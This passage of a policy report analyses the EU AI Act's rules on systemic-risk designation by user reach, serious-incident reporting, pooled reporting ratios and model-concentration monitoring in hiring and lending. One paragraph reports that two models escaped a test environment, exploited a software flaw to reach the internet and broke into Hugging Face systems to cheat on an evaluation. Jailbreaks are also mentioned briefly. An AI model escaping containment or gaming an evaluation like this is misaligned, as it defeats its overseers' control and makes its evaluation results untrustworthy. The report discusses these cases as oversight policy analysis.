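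A model that reaches 10,000 business users is presumed to have a market impact, but this does not automatically put it in the systemic-risk class. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 52*, the Commission may designate a model based on the Annex XIII criteria but does not have to. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. According to guidelines from the European Commission (2025), only training compute currently triggers a provider's duty to notify, so the Commission may have to find out for itself that a model has reached 10,000 business users.

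A designated provider takes on the duties as soon as the Commission informs it. After six months, it can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons, which might include a large fall in use. The Commission does not appear to have designated any model on these grounds yet. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to confidentiality, so a designation should eventually become public.

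### How small biases could add up

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for taking reach into account. It proposes reach as one criterion among several, so it does not argue that wide use alone should be enough. It is an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre and does not represent the Commission's position. However, the Joint Research Centre (2025) expects the collection it belongs to, which also includes Vanschoren's survey of benchmarks, to inform work under the Act.

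Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with chatbots that influence what people read and how they think about a subject. For example, a model might tend to argue against regulating AI when asked about it. One such answer rarely matters much. But if ten million people ask the same model in a year, and its slant changes the mind of one in 500, then 20,000 people have moved in the same direction. If those ten million had been spread across ten models with different slants, some of the changes would have cancelled out.

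The study's other examples are gender stereotypes in creative writing, treating American customs as the norm, and misleading answers about climate change. Any reasonably capable model can have these faults, and they do harm through ordinary use, whereas dangerous capabilities are more closely tied to deliberate misuse. Röttger and colleagues think reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they think the harms are almost certainly happening already because so many people use these models.

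That is an inference, since the study does not measure changes in people's opinions. Spiro's forecasting study tested for such an influence, but its result was inconclusive.

### How the proposal counts users

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model by giving it an input and getting a response. Someone who reads an AI-written article or receives an automated decision does not count. They argue that including such people would put every internet user within reach of every major model and make the number useless to regulators. The definition also excludes the bookkeeper, who never typed anything into the five screening tools.

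An app's operator would count the registered users who sent a particular model more than a set number of requests in a month. If the app does not require registration, the operator would count internet addresses instead, which is less exact because one person may use several.

Users are harder to count when they reach a model through a programming interface, which lets other software send requests to the model. The company running the interface sees only customer accounts, and an account might belong to one student or to a firm whose own app has a million users. Röttger and colleagues would therefore have the company report the account and the app's owner report its million users. They accept that this would count some people twice, such as those who use the same model through two apps, but expect the effect on the total to be negligible.

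Every organisation above a reporting threshold would send the authority a monthly file with one line per model, and the authority would add up the users of each model. The proposal has two main thresholds:

| Threshold | What it counts | Likely level | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Users of all the general-purpose models that one organisation offers | Thousands | Hundreds of organisations have to report |
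| Trigger | Users of one model across all organisations | Millions | The model's reach counts towards its systemic risk |

Nobody can set these numbers precisely yet, because there is little public information on how many people use each model, especially within the EU. Röttger and colleagues suggest that reporting begin several months before the authority fixes the thresholds. The authority could then adjust the reporting threshold to cover, say, 90% of users or the 100 largest organisations. It would also have to decide how many requests a month make someone a user. Röttger and colleagues recommend a minimum of more than one, to exclude people who tried the model once, but low enough to include casual users.

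A threshold of millions of users would often give a different result from the annex's presumption. If 10,000 small firms each had 20 people using a model, the model would meet the presumption with 200,000 users.

### Models that anyone can download

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can count the accounts that use it. Once people can download the model and run it themselves, the provider no longer sees what happens to the copies. Download counts don't show how many people use the model, because one download might serve a single hobbyist or all the customers of a bank.

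Röttger and colleagues reject download counts and other signs of popularity, such as search volume and news coverage, because none of them shows how many people in the EU used a model in a given month, or when that number falls. They also reject surveys, because people often don't know which model they are using, let alone which version.

Instead, they would count users wherever an organisation runs a copy of the model, whether as a public service or an internal tool. They leave out individuals who run it only for themselves, because there are probably too few of them to affect a threshold in the millions.

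This would place the reporting duty on many organisations that are not legally the model's provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to another company's online repository remains the provider. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the Act allows an authority to demand such reports. If it doesn't, the authority would have to rely on voluntary reports for the models whose use their providers know least about.

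Adapted copies also make it harder to count a model's users. If 100 firms each fine-tune the same free model and serve 50,000 people, they have five million users in total, but each version falls far below a threshold in the millions. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a firm that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most fine-tuning uses far less, which suggests adding the users together. But fine-tuning can change which mistakes a model makes, so the five million people might not all face the same bias.

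Designation would also create problems for developers of free, open-source models. They are exempt from some documentation duties, but lose that exemption if their model enters the systemic-risk class. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A written while the Code of Practice was still in draft, acknowledges that the systemic-risk duties may be harder to carry out after an open release. A small developer could acquire those duties because other companies had made its model popular, when it could no longer recall the copies already released.

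### Would the duties reduce these harms?

Röttger and colleagues also asked whether classifying a model would lead its provider to reduce the risks from reach. They examined the third draft of the Code, the latest at the time, and found that reach played only a small part in it. The four risks that every provider had to assess all concerned frontier capabilities, while discrimination and harm to democratic processes were listed only for possible consideration.

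Still, most of the duties were general enough to apply to bias. A provider could report tests for political slant in its Model Report as easily as tests of whether the model helps with weapons. Röttger and colleagues concluded that the draft's commitments seemed compatible with addressing risks from reach. This finding is modest, because a provider could use the process to reduce bias but might not have to.

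The final Code goes somewhat further by making fundamental rights and society as a whole starting points for every provider. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the Code's examples include harm to democratic processes. Of the four specified risks, only harmful manipulation is close to the worry about political influence.

The final text has a gap, however, for a model designated only because of its reach. If the model has no high-impact capabilities, its provider could argue that none of the model's biases pass the Code's capability test. The provider would still have to assess the four specified risks, but most of these are unlikely to come from a weak model. Its report to the AI Office might then cover whether the model can help someone build a weapon but omit the biases in its answers. To prevent this, the Commission would probably have to state that risks arising from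 a designated model's reach count as systemic.

### A law for frontier models or for popular ones?

The Commission's power to designate a model for wide use alone depends on how it reads the Act. Article 51 allows it to designate a model with "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The words "or an impact" would add nothing if only capabilities mattered, which suggests that impact alone can be enough. The Commission's questions and answers support this reading, since they name reach as one way a model below the frontier could pose systemic risks. Under the guidelines, the Commission can accept a provider's argument that its model is not at the frontier and still designate it later under Annex XIII.

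Opponents can point to the capability test in Article 3(65). The guidelines apply this test strictly when a provider contests its classification, so a provider can show that its model poses no systemic risk by showing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. It is hard to see how wide use could then create such a risk in the same model. The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page also describes the safety chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, as the chapter's lead drafters had assumed. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

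Röttger and colleagues also list practical objections but do not weigh them. More providers would have to comply, and the rules might lose their focus on what some people consider the gravest dangers. Action against bias could be politically contentious. The AI Office, which already has few staff, would need experts on social effects as well as on security.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, already covers some of the same harms. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU to assess risks to elections, fundamental rights and users' well-being, among others. The European Commission applied this rule to ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The designation shows that a legal trigger based on user numbers can work,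 at least when a company counts the users of its own service.

But that law applies to ChatGPT as a search engine, not to the model behind it, so it does not cover other companies' products built on the same model. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users are only some of its EU users. They argue that OpenAI's risk assessment could also cover the ordinary chat function, but the Commission has not settled this.

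Supporters argue more convincingly that the AI Act's wording allows the Commission to designate a popular model, but opponents have the stronger case that the duties were designed for something else. Designation would make most sense for a widely used chatbot with a demonstrated bias that the Digital Services Act does not cover, and even then only if the Commission specified which risks the provider had to assess.

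### Fifty million users or forty lenders

A user count can also miss important models. Suppose 50 million people in the EU use one model to write emails and find recipes. A second model has only 40 business customers, all mortgage lenders, and they use it to decide 700,000 of the million mortgage applications made in one country each year.

Under the definition in the Joint Research Centre study, the first model has a reach of 50 million. The second might have a reach of 2,000 if loan officers type questions into it, or 40 if the lenders' software sends it applications automatically. The second model also falls far short of the annex's 10,000 business users. Yet if its mistakes cause lenders to wrongly refuse 1% of the applications, that is 7,000 a year, and a household that tries another lender will often be assessed by the same model again.

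Röttger and colleagues recognise that a model could pose systemic risk because of where organisations use it, such as in infrastructure, healthcare or finance. They leave such cases out of scope, along with effects of AI in general, such as job losses. They note that other parts of the AI Act regulate lending. But those rules apply to each lender's system separately, so all 40 systems could comply while refusing loans to the same households.

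The Commission might still be able to designate the second model. The figure of 10,000 business users creates a presumption and is not a minimum, so the Commission could try to show that a model with 40 customers has a high impact on the EU market. It would have to argue that "reach" includes the people whose applications the model helps decide, and no criterion in the annex covers how important a model's decisions are or how many decisions depend on it.

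The Commission can amend the annex to add such a criterion. To apply it, officials would need to know what share of mortgage decisions depends on each model, and none of the 40 lenders could work that out from its own records.

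## Can incident reports reveal a failure that many deployments share?

None of the 40 mortgage lenders could tell from its own records that the others were refusing the same households. But if every lender reported its mistakes to one authority, officials could compare the reports and look for a common cause. Drug regulators find side effects this way, even though a doctor who reports one may have seen only a single case.

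Two reporting duties in the AI Act could supply such reports. One applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the other to providers of high-risk systems, such as vendors of CV-screening software. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the duty for high-risk systems is partly meant to give authorities early warning of harmful patterns.

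### What counts as a serious incident

Under the Act, an incident or malfunction involving an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly causes a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Wrongful rejections by employers or benefits offices would usually count as serious only if they breached the law on fundamental rights.

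In its draft guidance, the European Commission limits that category to breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale, because authorities could otherwise receive many reports that need no action. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, and a credit-scoring system that excludes people whose names come from a certain region.

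An AI system's mistake counts as a cause of harm if the harm would probably not have occurred without it, even if the system doesn't make the final decision. This can happen when an employer considers only the applicants who pass an automated screen. The Commission's guidance was due by August 2025 but does not appear to be final.

### From an employer to Brussels

Suppose an employer discovers that its screening tool has rejected hundreds of women because they took career breaks. Under the draft guidance, the employer should tell the vendor within 24 hours, and then the national market surveillance authority, which checks that products comply with EU law. If the vendor doesn't answer within 24 hours, the employer takes over the vendor's reporting duties.

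The European Union's *Article 73* sets out the vendor's own duties. The vendor must report an incident to the authority in the country where it occurred as soon as it finds a likely causal link between the tool and the incident, and in most cases within 15 days of learning of the incident. It must also investigate and correct the problem. Before telling the authorities, it may not alter the tool in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also inform the public bodies that enforce fundamental-rights law and immediately notify the Commission, so the Commission should receive reports from all 27 member states.

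Article 73 does not require the vendor to report an incident to the company whose model it uses. The Code of Practice partly fills this gap. Under Commitment 9 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, model providers tell vendors, users and others how to report incidents to them or to the AI Office. Providers also look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. When a provider learns that its model was involved in a serious incident, it reports to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities.

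The two sets of deadlines largely match:

| Type of incident | Model provider, under the Code | Provider of a high-risk system, under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement of people's rights or interests across several countries | No separate deadline | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
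| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

The model provider's first report gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, and what the provider has done or recommends. The provider updates the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report, due within 60 days of the resolution, adds an analysis of the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs, and any related patterns the provider found while monitoring the model. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates the Commission's form for these reports to November 2025.

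Latham & Watkins' *GPAI Model Obligations in Force and Final GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) observes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting an incident unclear. One reason is that the Act defines serious incidents only for AI systems, so a model provider has to work out how the definition applies to a model inside someone else's product.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and toys.

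The amendments did not postpone Article 73, so its original start date of 2 August 2026 appears to stand. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the amendments did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. They also postponed the employer's duty to tell the vendor about an incident. The amendments don't state the consequence, but a vendor of hiring software probably has nothing to report under Article 73 until December 2027.

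Some vendors may not have to report even then. The rules apply to systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, including older benefits software, must comply by August 2030 regardless, but a private employer could keep using an old screening tool indefinitely. If the vendor replaced the model inside that tool, the authorities would have to decide whether this was a significant change.

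Under the amendments, companies that sell high-risk systems built on their own models report directly to the AI Office, with some exceptions. The AI Office then passes the information to the national authority where the company is based. If an AI developer sold hiring software built on its own model, the AI Office would receive incident reports about both the software and the model from the same company. The bookkeeper's five vendors would still report to national authorities because they use another company's model.

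### Five rejections, no incident

Both duties begin when someone notices a harm and connects it to an AI system. In the bookkeeper's case, five employers each see one ordinary rejection, so none has anything to report.

Even if a vendor looked into her case, it might not find a serious incident. The draft guidance describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as, among other things, performance below the level stated in the technical documentation. If a tool's documentation gives an error rate of 20% and the tool wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants, it is performing as documented. The guidance also lists misclassifications as examples of incidents, so her rejection might count as one. But the overlap with four other tools would not appear as a deviation in the performance of the vendor's own tool.

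Her rejections might not breach any fundamental-rights law either, since an unusual career is not normally a protected characteristic. Rejecting women who had taken career breaks could be a breach, but each vendor would probably count only its own product's rejections. If five vendors' tools each wrongly rejected 200 women, every vendor might decide that the number was too small to report, although the tools had rejected 1,000 applications in total.

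The Act's category of "widespread infringement" would not necessarily combine those numbers. One of its two tests covers breaches with common features in at least three countries, but only if the same company commits them. The other covers harm to people's collective interests in at least two countries besides the one where the breach began or the company is based. Breaches by five vendors that each sell in only one country would meet neither test.

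Each of the five tools' mistakes was necessary for the bookkeeper to be shut out everywhere, since she would have passed at least one screen if any tool had judged her correctly. Causation is therefore less of an obstacle than the fact that no vendor knows about the other four mistakes.

### Near misses and grouped reports

The Code could bring related cases together because a provider's final report on a serious incident must include any patterns from its monitoring that it can reasonably connect to that incident. These patterns can include combined data on near misses, which the Code defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. If a provider reports that one vendor's product discriminated against hundreds of applicants, and the provider's monitoring shows smaller clusters of similar rejections at four other vendors, those clusters would belong in the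 report.

But under the Code, providers need to describe these patterns only when they report a serious incident. If none of the five vendors' cases is serious enough on its own, the provider doesn't have to report the pattern. The bookkeeper's rejections also don't fit the idea of a near miss well, because she has already been harmed.

The Code also lets a provider cover several similar serious incidents in one report if they occur within the reporting period. The AI Office could then see incidents from five vendors together. However, each incident must qualify as serious on its own, and the provider decides whether to combine them. Grouping can also hide a pattern from an analyst who counts reports rather than incidents, because one report may cover sixty incidents.

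### Complaints from vendors and applicants

A vendor that suspects the model behind its product is at fault can complain directly to the Commission. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) appeared on 31 July, two days before the AI Office could begin enforcing the rules for these models. It covers complaints that a model provider has broken Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, which contain the provider's duties on documentation, copyright, risk assessment and incident reporting.

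A flaw in a model does not by itself breach those articles, so the vendor would have to argue, for example, that the provider had failed to assess a systemic risk or report a serious incident. The vendor would also have to identify itself and give the Commission enough information to investigate. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Commission keeps personal data from the file for ten years after closing it, and that the accused provider can see the file when defending itself. A vendor whose whole product depends on that provider has a strong commercial reason not to complain. People who work with AI companies can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

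Applicants have fewer options. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts complaints from the public, but only about AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, and it excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55. The bookkeeper could not use it against the model's provider, and she would have little evidence anyway. According to the Commission's *AI Act* overview, people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, which can make it hard to tell whether an employer has treated someone unfairly.

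### How pooled reports could reveal a common cause

Drug regulators often receive reports of side effects without knowing how many people took each drug. One method they use is the proportional reporting ratio, which Stephen Evans, Patrick Waller and Susan Davis described in 2001. It compares the share of a drug's reports that concern a particular side effect with the same share for all other drugs.

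An authority could do the same with AI models. Suppose it has 2,000 reports about AI systems, and 400 of them involve products built on model M:

| Underlying model | Wrongly denied benefits | Other problems | All reports | Share about denied benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 60 | 340 | 400 | 15% |
| All other models | 80 | 1,520 | 1,600 | 5% |

proportional reporting ratio = (60 ÷ 400) ÷ (80 ÷ 1,600) = 15% ÷ 5% = 3

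If denied benefits made up the same share of M's reports as of the others', there would be 20 such reports about M instead of 60. Evans and his colleagues considered a result worth investigating if there were at least three cases, the ratio was at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic was at least 4. That statistic measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the model and the type of problem were unrelated. Here it is about 49, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

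The method works only if the reports name the underlying model. Suppose M's 400 reports concern 20 products, and each product has 20 reports, including three about denied benefits. An analyst who knew only the product names would have to compare each product with all the rest. Each product would have a ratio of about 2.2 but a chi-squared statistic of only about 2, so none would meet the threshold.

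The ratio can also differ between versions of M. If 100 of M's reports concern its latest version, and 45 of those are about denied benefits, the ratio for that version is 9. The older versions, with 15 such reports out of 300, have a ratio of 1. Investigators would then look at what changed in the latest version.

Reports under the Code must identify the model involved. Article 73 does not list what a report on a high-risk system must contain, so the contents depend on the reporting form. The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), begins with administrative details such as when the incident occurred and when the company detected it. To pool the reports, the authority would also need the model's name and version, which a vendor may have to get from the model's provider.

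### What the ratio can miss

A high ratio can reflect who uses a model. Suppose 300 of M's 400 reports come from benefits agencies, compared with 400 of the 1,600 reports on other models. Among reports from benefits agencies, wrongful denials make up 20% in both groups (60 of 300 and 80 of 400), so the ratio is 1 instead of 3. M looked worse only because a larger share of its reports came from these agencies. The authority would therefore need to know what each system does as well as which model it runs on.

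The ratio also misses a failure that all models share. If 240 of the 1,600 reports on other models concerned denied benefits, the share would be 15% everywhere and the ratio would be 1. Claimants would be worse off than in the original example, but the comparison would no longer single out any model. Similarly, Jo and colleagues found with test questions that overlap among models was hardest to detect when all the available models were alike.

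Even a correct signal would not show that every system was refusing the same people. The 60 reports might concern 60 people who were each refused once and then succeeded elsewhere. The reports could help investigators find a flaw in M, but not count the people whom every system refuses.

### Why companies may not report

In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. Underreporting need not distort the ratio if all kinds of report are equally likely to go missing. If only a tenth of the reports in the example arrived, 6 of M's 40 reports would concern denied benefits, compared with 8 of 160 for the other models. The ratio would still be 3, but the chi-squared statistic would fall to about 5, just above the threshold.

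Selective underreporting distorts the ratio more. Suppose M's vendors reported every technical fault but withheld two-thirds of the wrongful denials because they feared lawsuits. M would then have 20 wrongful-denial reports out of 360, and the ratio would fall to 1.1.

The Code tries to reduce this fear by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission takes the same position on its form for model providers, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But a vendor that reports hundreds of discriminatory rejections still gives an authority something to investigate. Latham & Watkins note that thorough documentation may help companies defend themselves against claims for damages. This is a reason to keep good records, but not necessarily to share them.

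The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 suggests that officials may first learn of even a conspicuous event from outside the formal reporting route. Stan reports that two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's live systems to cheat on an evaluation. Under the Code, a provider should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. A leading member of the European Parliament said that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog.

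That remark leaves open whether OpenAI also reported the incident to the AI Office confidentially. It is disputed whether the Act applied to an intrusion during testing, and the AI Office could not yet enforce the rules. Still, this incident had a known victim and an identifiable cause, whereas five employers who reject the same bookkeeper don't know there is anything to report.

### Would other reporting schemes do better?

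California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, would not cover the bookkeeper's case. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell an authority with jurisdiction, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so a million small, separate decisions would not qualify, however much harm they did in total.

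The OECD's definition of an incident fits shared failures better than the AI Act's, which refers to an incident or malfunction of a single system. As quoted in the Commission's draft guidance, the OECD definition covers an event, circumstance or "series of events" in which "one or more AI systems" lead to harm. Five rejections by five products could therefore count as one incident if they violated human rights or laws protecting those rights. The OECD has developed a common reporting framework so that countries can collect comparable information, but it is voluntary. Even with it, someone would have to notice that the five rejections were connected.

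*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting flaws whether or not they have caused an incident. The proposal is modelled on computer security, where researchers routinely report weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Outside testers would file standardised reports, and companies would promise not to sue testers who followed agreed rules. A coordination centre would pass each report to everyone it might concern, because some flaws carry over from one provider's model to another's. The best-known examples are jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules and that often work on several companies' models.

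This would suit the bookkeeper's case better than waiting for an incident. A researcher could send the model pairs of CVs that differ only in how conventional the career is, find that it marks down the unusual ones, and report this without identifying a rejected applicant. The centre could alert all five vendors, who might correct the fault before more people applied, and other model providers could check for the same fault. But the report would not show how many people all five tools had already rejected, because that depends on who applied to which employers.

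## What would regulators have to monitor, and how could they get the data?

A warning about a flawed model can reach all five of the bookkeeper's vendors even if nobody knows how many people the flaw has already shut out. To count them, a regulator would need three kinds of data: which model each product uses, what share of the decisions in a field each model handles, and whether different deployers are failing the same people.

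| Data | Who holds it now | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The model behind each product | Each vendor, for its own products | Vendors may treat it as a trade secret, and they can switch models at any time |
| Each model's share of decisions | Nobody, for a whole field | Providers count requests, vendors count assessments, and nobody combines the two |
| Whether deployers fail the same people | Nobody, because each deployer has only its own decisions | Privacy law, the lack of a common identifier, and uncertainty about who deserved to succeed |

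A regulator could count the people rejected everywhere without knowing anything about the models used, but it could not then tell whether a shared model was the cause.

### Which model is behind each product?

The vendor usually knows which model its product uses, because it either pays for access to the model or runs its own copy. It may know less if it buys access through another software company, which may be choosing between several models. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how such intermediaries make AI supply chains more complex as dependencies build on one another. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether what a vendor calls a model is a single machine-learned model or a system with many parts, some of them programmed by hand, as *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) notes. A useful register would therefore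 list every general-purpose model that affects a product's results, with its version and dates of use.

In *Ecosystem Graphs*, Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues (2023) tried to map these connections from public information, including the one between Microsoft's Bing and GPT-4. By March 2023 their map covered 128 models but only 70 applications.

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) automated the work in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. Their software runs Google searches about 36 large model providers for each month since November 2022, and a language model extracts the business relationships described in the results. The map draws on more than 13,000 documents and covers about 9,700 organisations. Each relationship links to its source, so anyone can check it.

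This map could help a regulator decide where to start looking, but it would probably not show that the bookkeeper's five vendors share a model. It links organisations rather than products. Cen and colleagues also acknowledge that public documents leave out private deals and that coverage is densest around the large providers. A small vendor that never announced its choice of model would be missing, and one that announced a partnership but later switched providers without saying so might still be linked to its old provider.

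The simplest solution is to require vendors to disclose which models they use, and EU law nearly does this already. Under the AI Act, the technical documentation for a high-risk system must describe any pre-trained systems from other companies that the vendor used, and authorities can request it. For hiring software, this will apply from December 2027. Vendors must also register high-risk systems in an EU database, where they have to provide information such as the system's purpose and general logic but not the name of the underlying model. Unless lawmakers added the model's name to the database, authorities would have to request the documentation from each vendor and compile the list themselves.

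Some vendors would object that their choice of model is commercially sensitive. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that companies can give such information to a government at little risk if the government keeps it secure. A regulator could keep the register confidential and publish only each model's share of a market. This would hide which vendor uses which model well enough in a market of fifty vendors, but in a market of three, each could easily work out what the others were using.

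### Can a regulator identify the model itself?

A regulator might also want to check what vendors tell it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to identify a model. A developer can train a model to give its name and version when asked. If the model can be downloaded, the developer can also hide a watermark in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Without a watermark, researchers can sometimes infer from the weights that one model is a fine-tuned copy of another.

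These methods work better on some products than others. A vendor can instruct a chatbot to give a false name, and a CV-screening tool may return only a score, leaving no text to examine. The regulator would need the vendor's cooperation or a legal power to demand the weights in order to inspect them. As of mid-2026, researchers were still studying whether watermarks survive fine-tuning and had not yet traced models' ancestry on a large scale. Someone determined to hide a model's origin can usually defeat these methods.

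The regulator could also run thousands of test CVs through a product and through the models it might be built on, then compare their unusual errors. A match as close as the one Elliot Kim and colleagues found between a Google model and a Writer model would justify asking the vendor for an explanation. A weaker match would be weak evidence that the product uses a particular model, because models from unrelated companies also share many mistakes.

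Documents from public agencies can also show signs of AI use. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran a commercial detector of AI-written text on 3,068 documents from ten US and Chinese government-related sources. The detector flagged almost nothing from 2021, but by 2026 four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI-assisted writing. On average, the detector flagged about 7% of the text in the Chinese documents and 5% in the American ones.

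This method needs no cooperation from the agency, so it can reveal uses that official lists leave out. US agencies have to publish inventories of their AI systems, but the defence department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and government auditors have found the inventories incomplete. However, Atkinson and O'Bryan say that reliably identifying the particular model is still unsolved. Signs of AI in a letter refusing benefits also wouldn't show that AI had made the decision, because the agency might have used it only to write the letter.

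Tests like these are therefore better for checking a register than for replacing one. They would also be expensive to run on every product. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad tracking of models could become surveillance of legitimate users and researchers. A regulator could instead test a small random sample of products and fine vendors that gave false answers.

### Ten vendors, three models

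Once a regulator knows which model each product uses, it can estimate deployment concentration, the share of decisions in one domain that rests on one model. Competition authorities already summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of every firm's squared percentage share. It ranges from close to 0, when there are many tiny firms, to 10,000, when one firm has the whole market.

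Suppose ten vendors each screen 10% of the job applications in a country. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares, is 10 × 10², or 1,000. US authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, so this market looks competitive. But suppose eight of the vendors use the same model and the other two each use a different one. The models' shares are then 80%, 10% and 10%, and the index is 80² + 10² + 10², or 6,600. An authority that looked only at the vendors' shares would have no reason to investigate.

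If some vendors refuse to answer, the regulator can calculate only a range for the index. Suppose four of the eight vendors that share a model don't say what they use. If the regulator assumes that each of those four has its own model, 40% of applications depend on the shared model and the index is 40² + 6 × 10², or 2,200. If it assumes that all four use the shared model, that share rises to 80% and the index to 6,600.

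The result also depends on how the regulator defines the market. Suppose the ten vendors all use different models, but each vendor serves only one of ten equally large regions. The national index is still 1,000, but within each region one model makes every decision, so the local index is 10,000 for an applicant who can't move. Regulators should therefore calculate shares over jobs that the same people could realistically apply for, even though this requires more detailed data.

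Regulators would have to measure how much each model is used, not just count the models on offer. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, analysed 418 models released up to February 2025 and found that production was spreading out, with nearly half of the models coming from more than a hundred smaller organisations. But even with all of those models available, 80% of the applications in a country could still go through one of them.

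Even an accurate index measures only dependence. Unlike the effective number of independent opinions, it doesn't account for how much the products' errors overlap. An index of 6,600 is a good reason to test the products together, but it doesn't show that they cause harm.

### Who knows how much each model is used?

To calculate the shares, the regulator also needs to know how many decisions each model handles, but model providers publish little that would help. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked whether 13 companies disclosed 100 items of information about their flagship models. They averaged about 41 out of 100. On the five items about usage data, such as how much people use the model and in which countries, they averaged 25%, and six companies, including Google and Meta, scored zero. On the seven items about impact, such as which outside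 products and businesses use the model most, they averaged 29%.

The overall average had been 58 the year before. But 55 of the 100 items were new, and Wan and colleagues had made some of the others stricter, so the fall doesn't mean companies disclosed that much less.

A company could also score well on usage data without disclosing much, because it could earn a point by saying that it lacked the information and naming the party it depended on to get it. IBM and Writer had the highest scores for usage data (80% and 100%), yet both said that they lacked information from deployers about how much the models were used and for what. No company published detailed figures on the amount of use. A company could get full marks on the item about outside products by naming only the five most important ones, which would rarely include a specialist hiring tool. The index also covers only flagship models,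 which hiring vendors may not use.

The California report by Bommasani and colleagues proposes getting the data instead from hosts, which offer models for download or run them on their own computers for customers. It suggests that hosts could publish regular reports on how widely each model has spread through the economy, based on downloads, queries or users. The main advantage is that these reports would cover freely downloadable models, whose developers often can't see who uses them.

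But hosts may not know what a query is for. If one vendor sends a single query per applicant and another sends twenty, the second will seem to handle twenty times as many applications even if both handle the same number. A vendor that runs a downloaded model on its own servers sends the host no queries, and Röttger and colleagues pointed out that download counts don't show how many people use a model.

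Some providers publish studies of what people do with their models. Anthropic's Economic Index uses software to sort conversations with its model Claude into types of work. The California report cites the index's finding that use was concentrated in software development and technical writing. In September 2025, OpenAI and outside economists published a similar study of ChatGPT, based on more than a million conversations. That study covered only consumer accounts, so it left out hiring software, which normally connects to a model through a programming interface. Anthropic's reports have included some business use through such an interface.

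These studies show what share of a model's use goes to a task, but a regulator needs to know what share of that task the model handles. Suppose 1% of one model's billion monthly requests assess job applicants, compared with 20% of another model's 10 million. The first model handles 10 million requests about applicants and the second only 2 million, even though hiring is a much smaller share of the first model's use.

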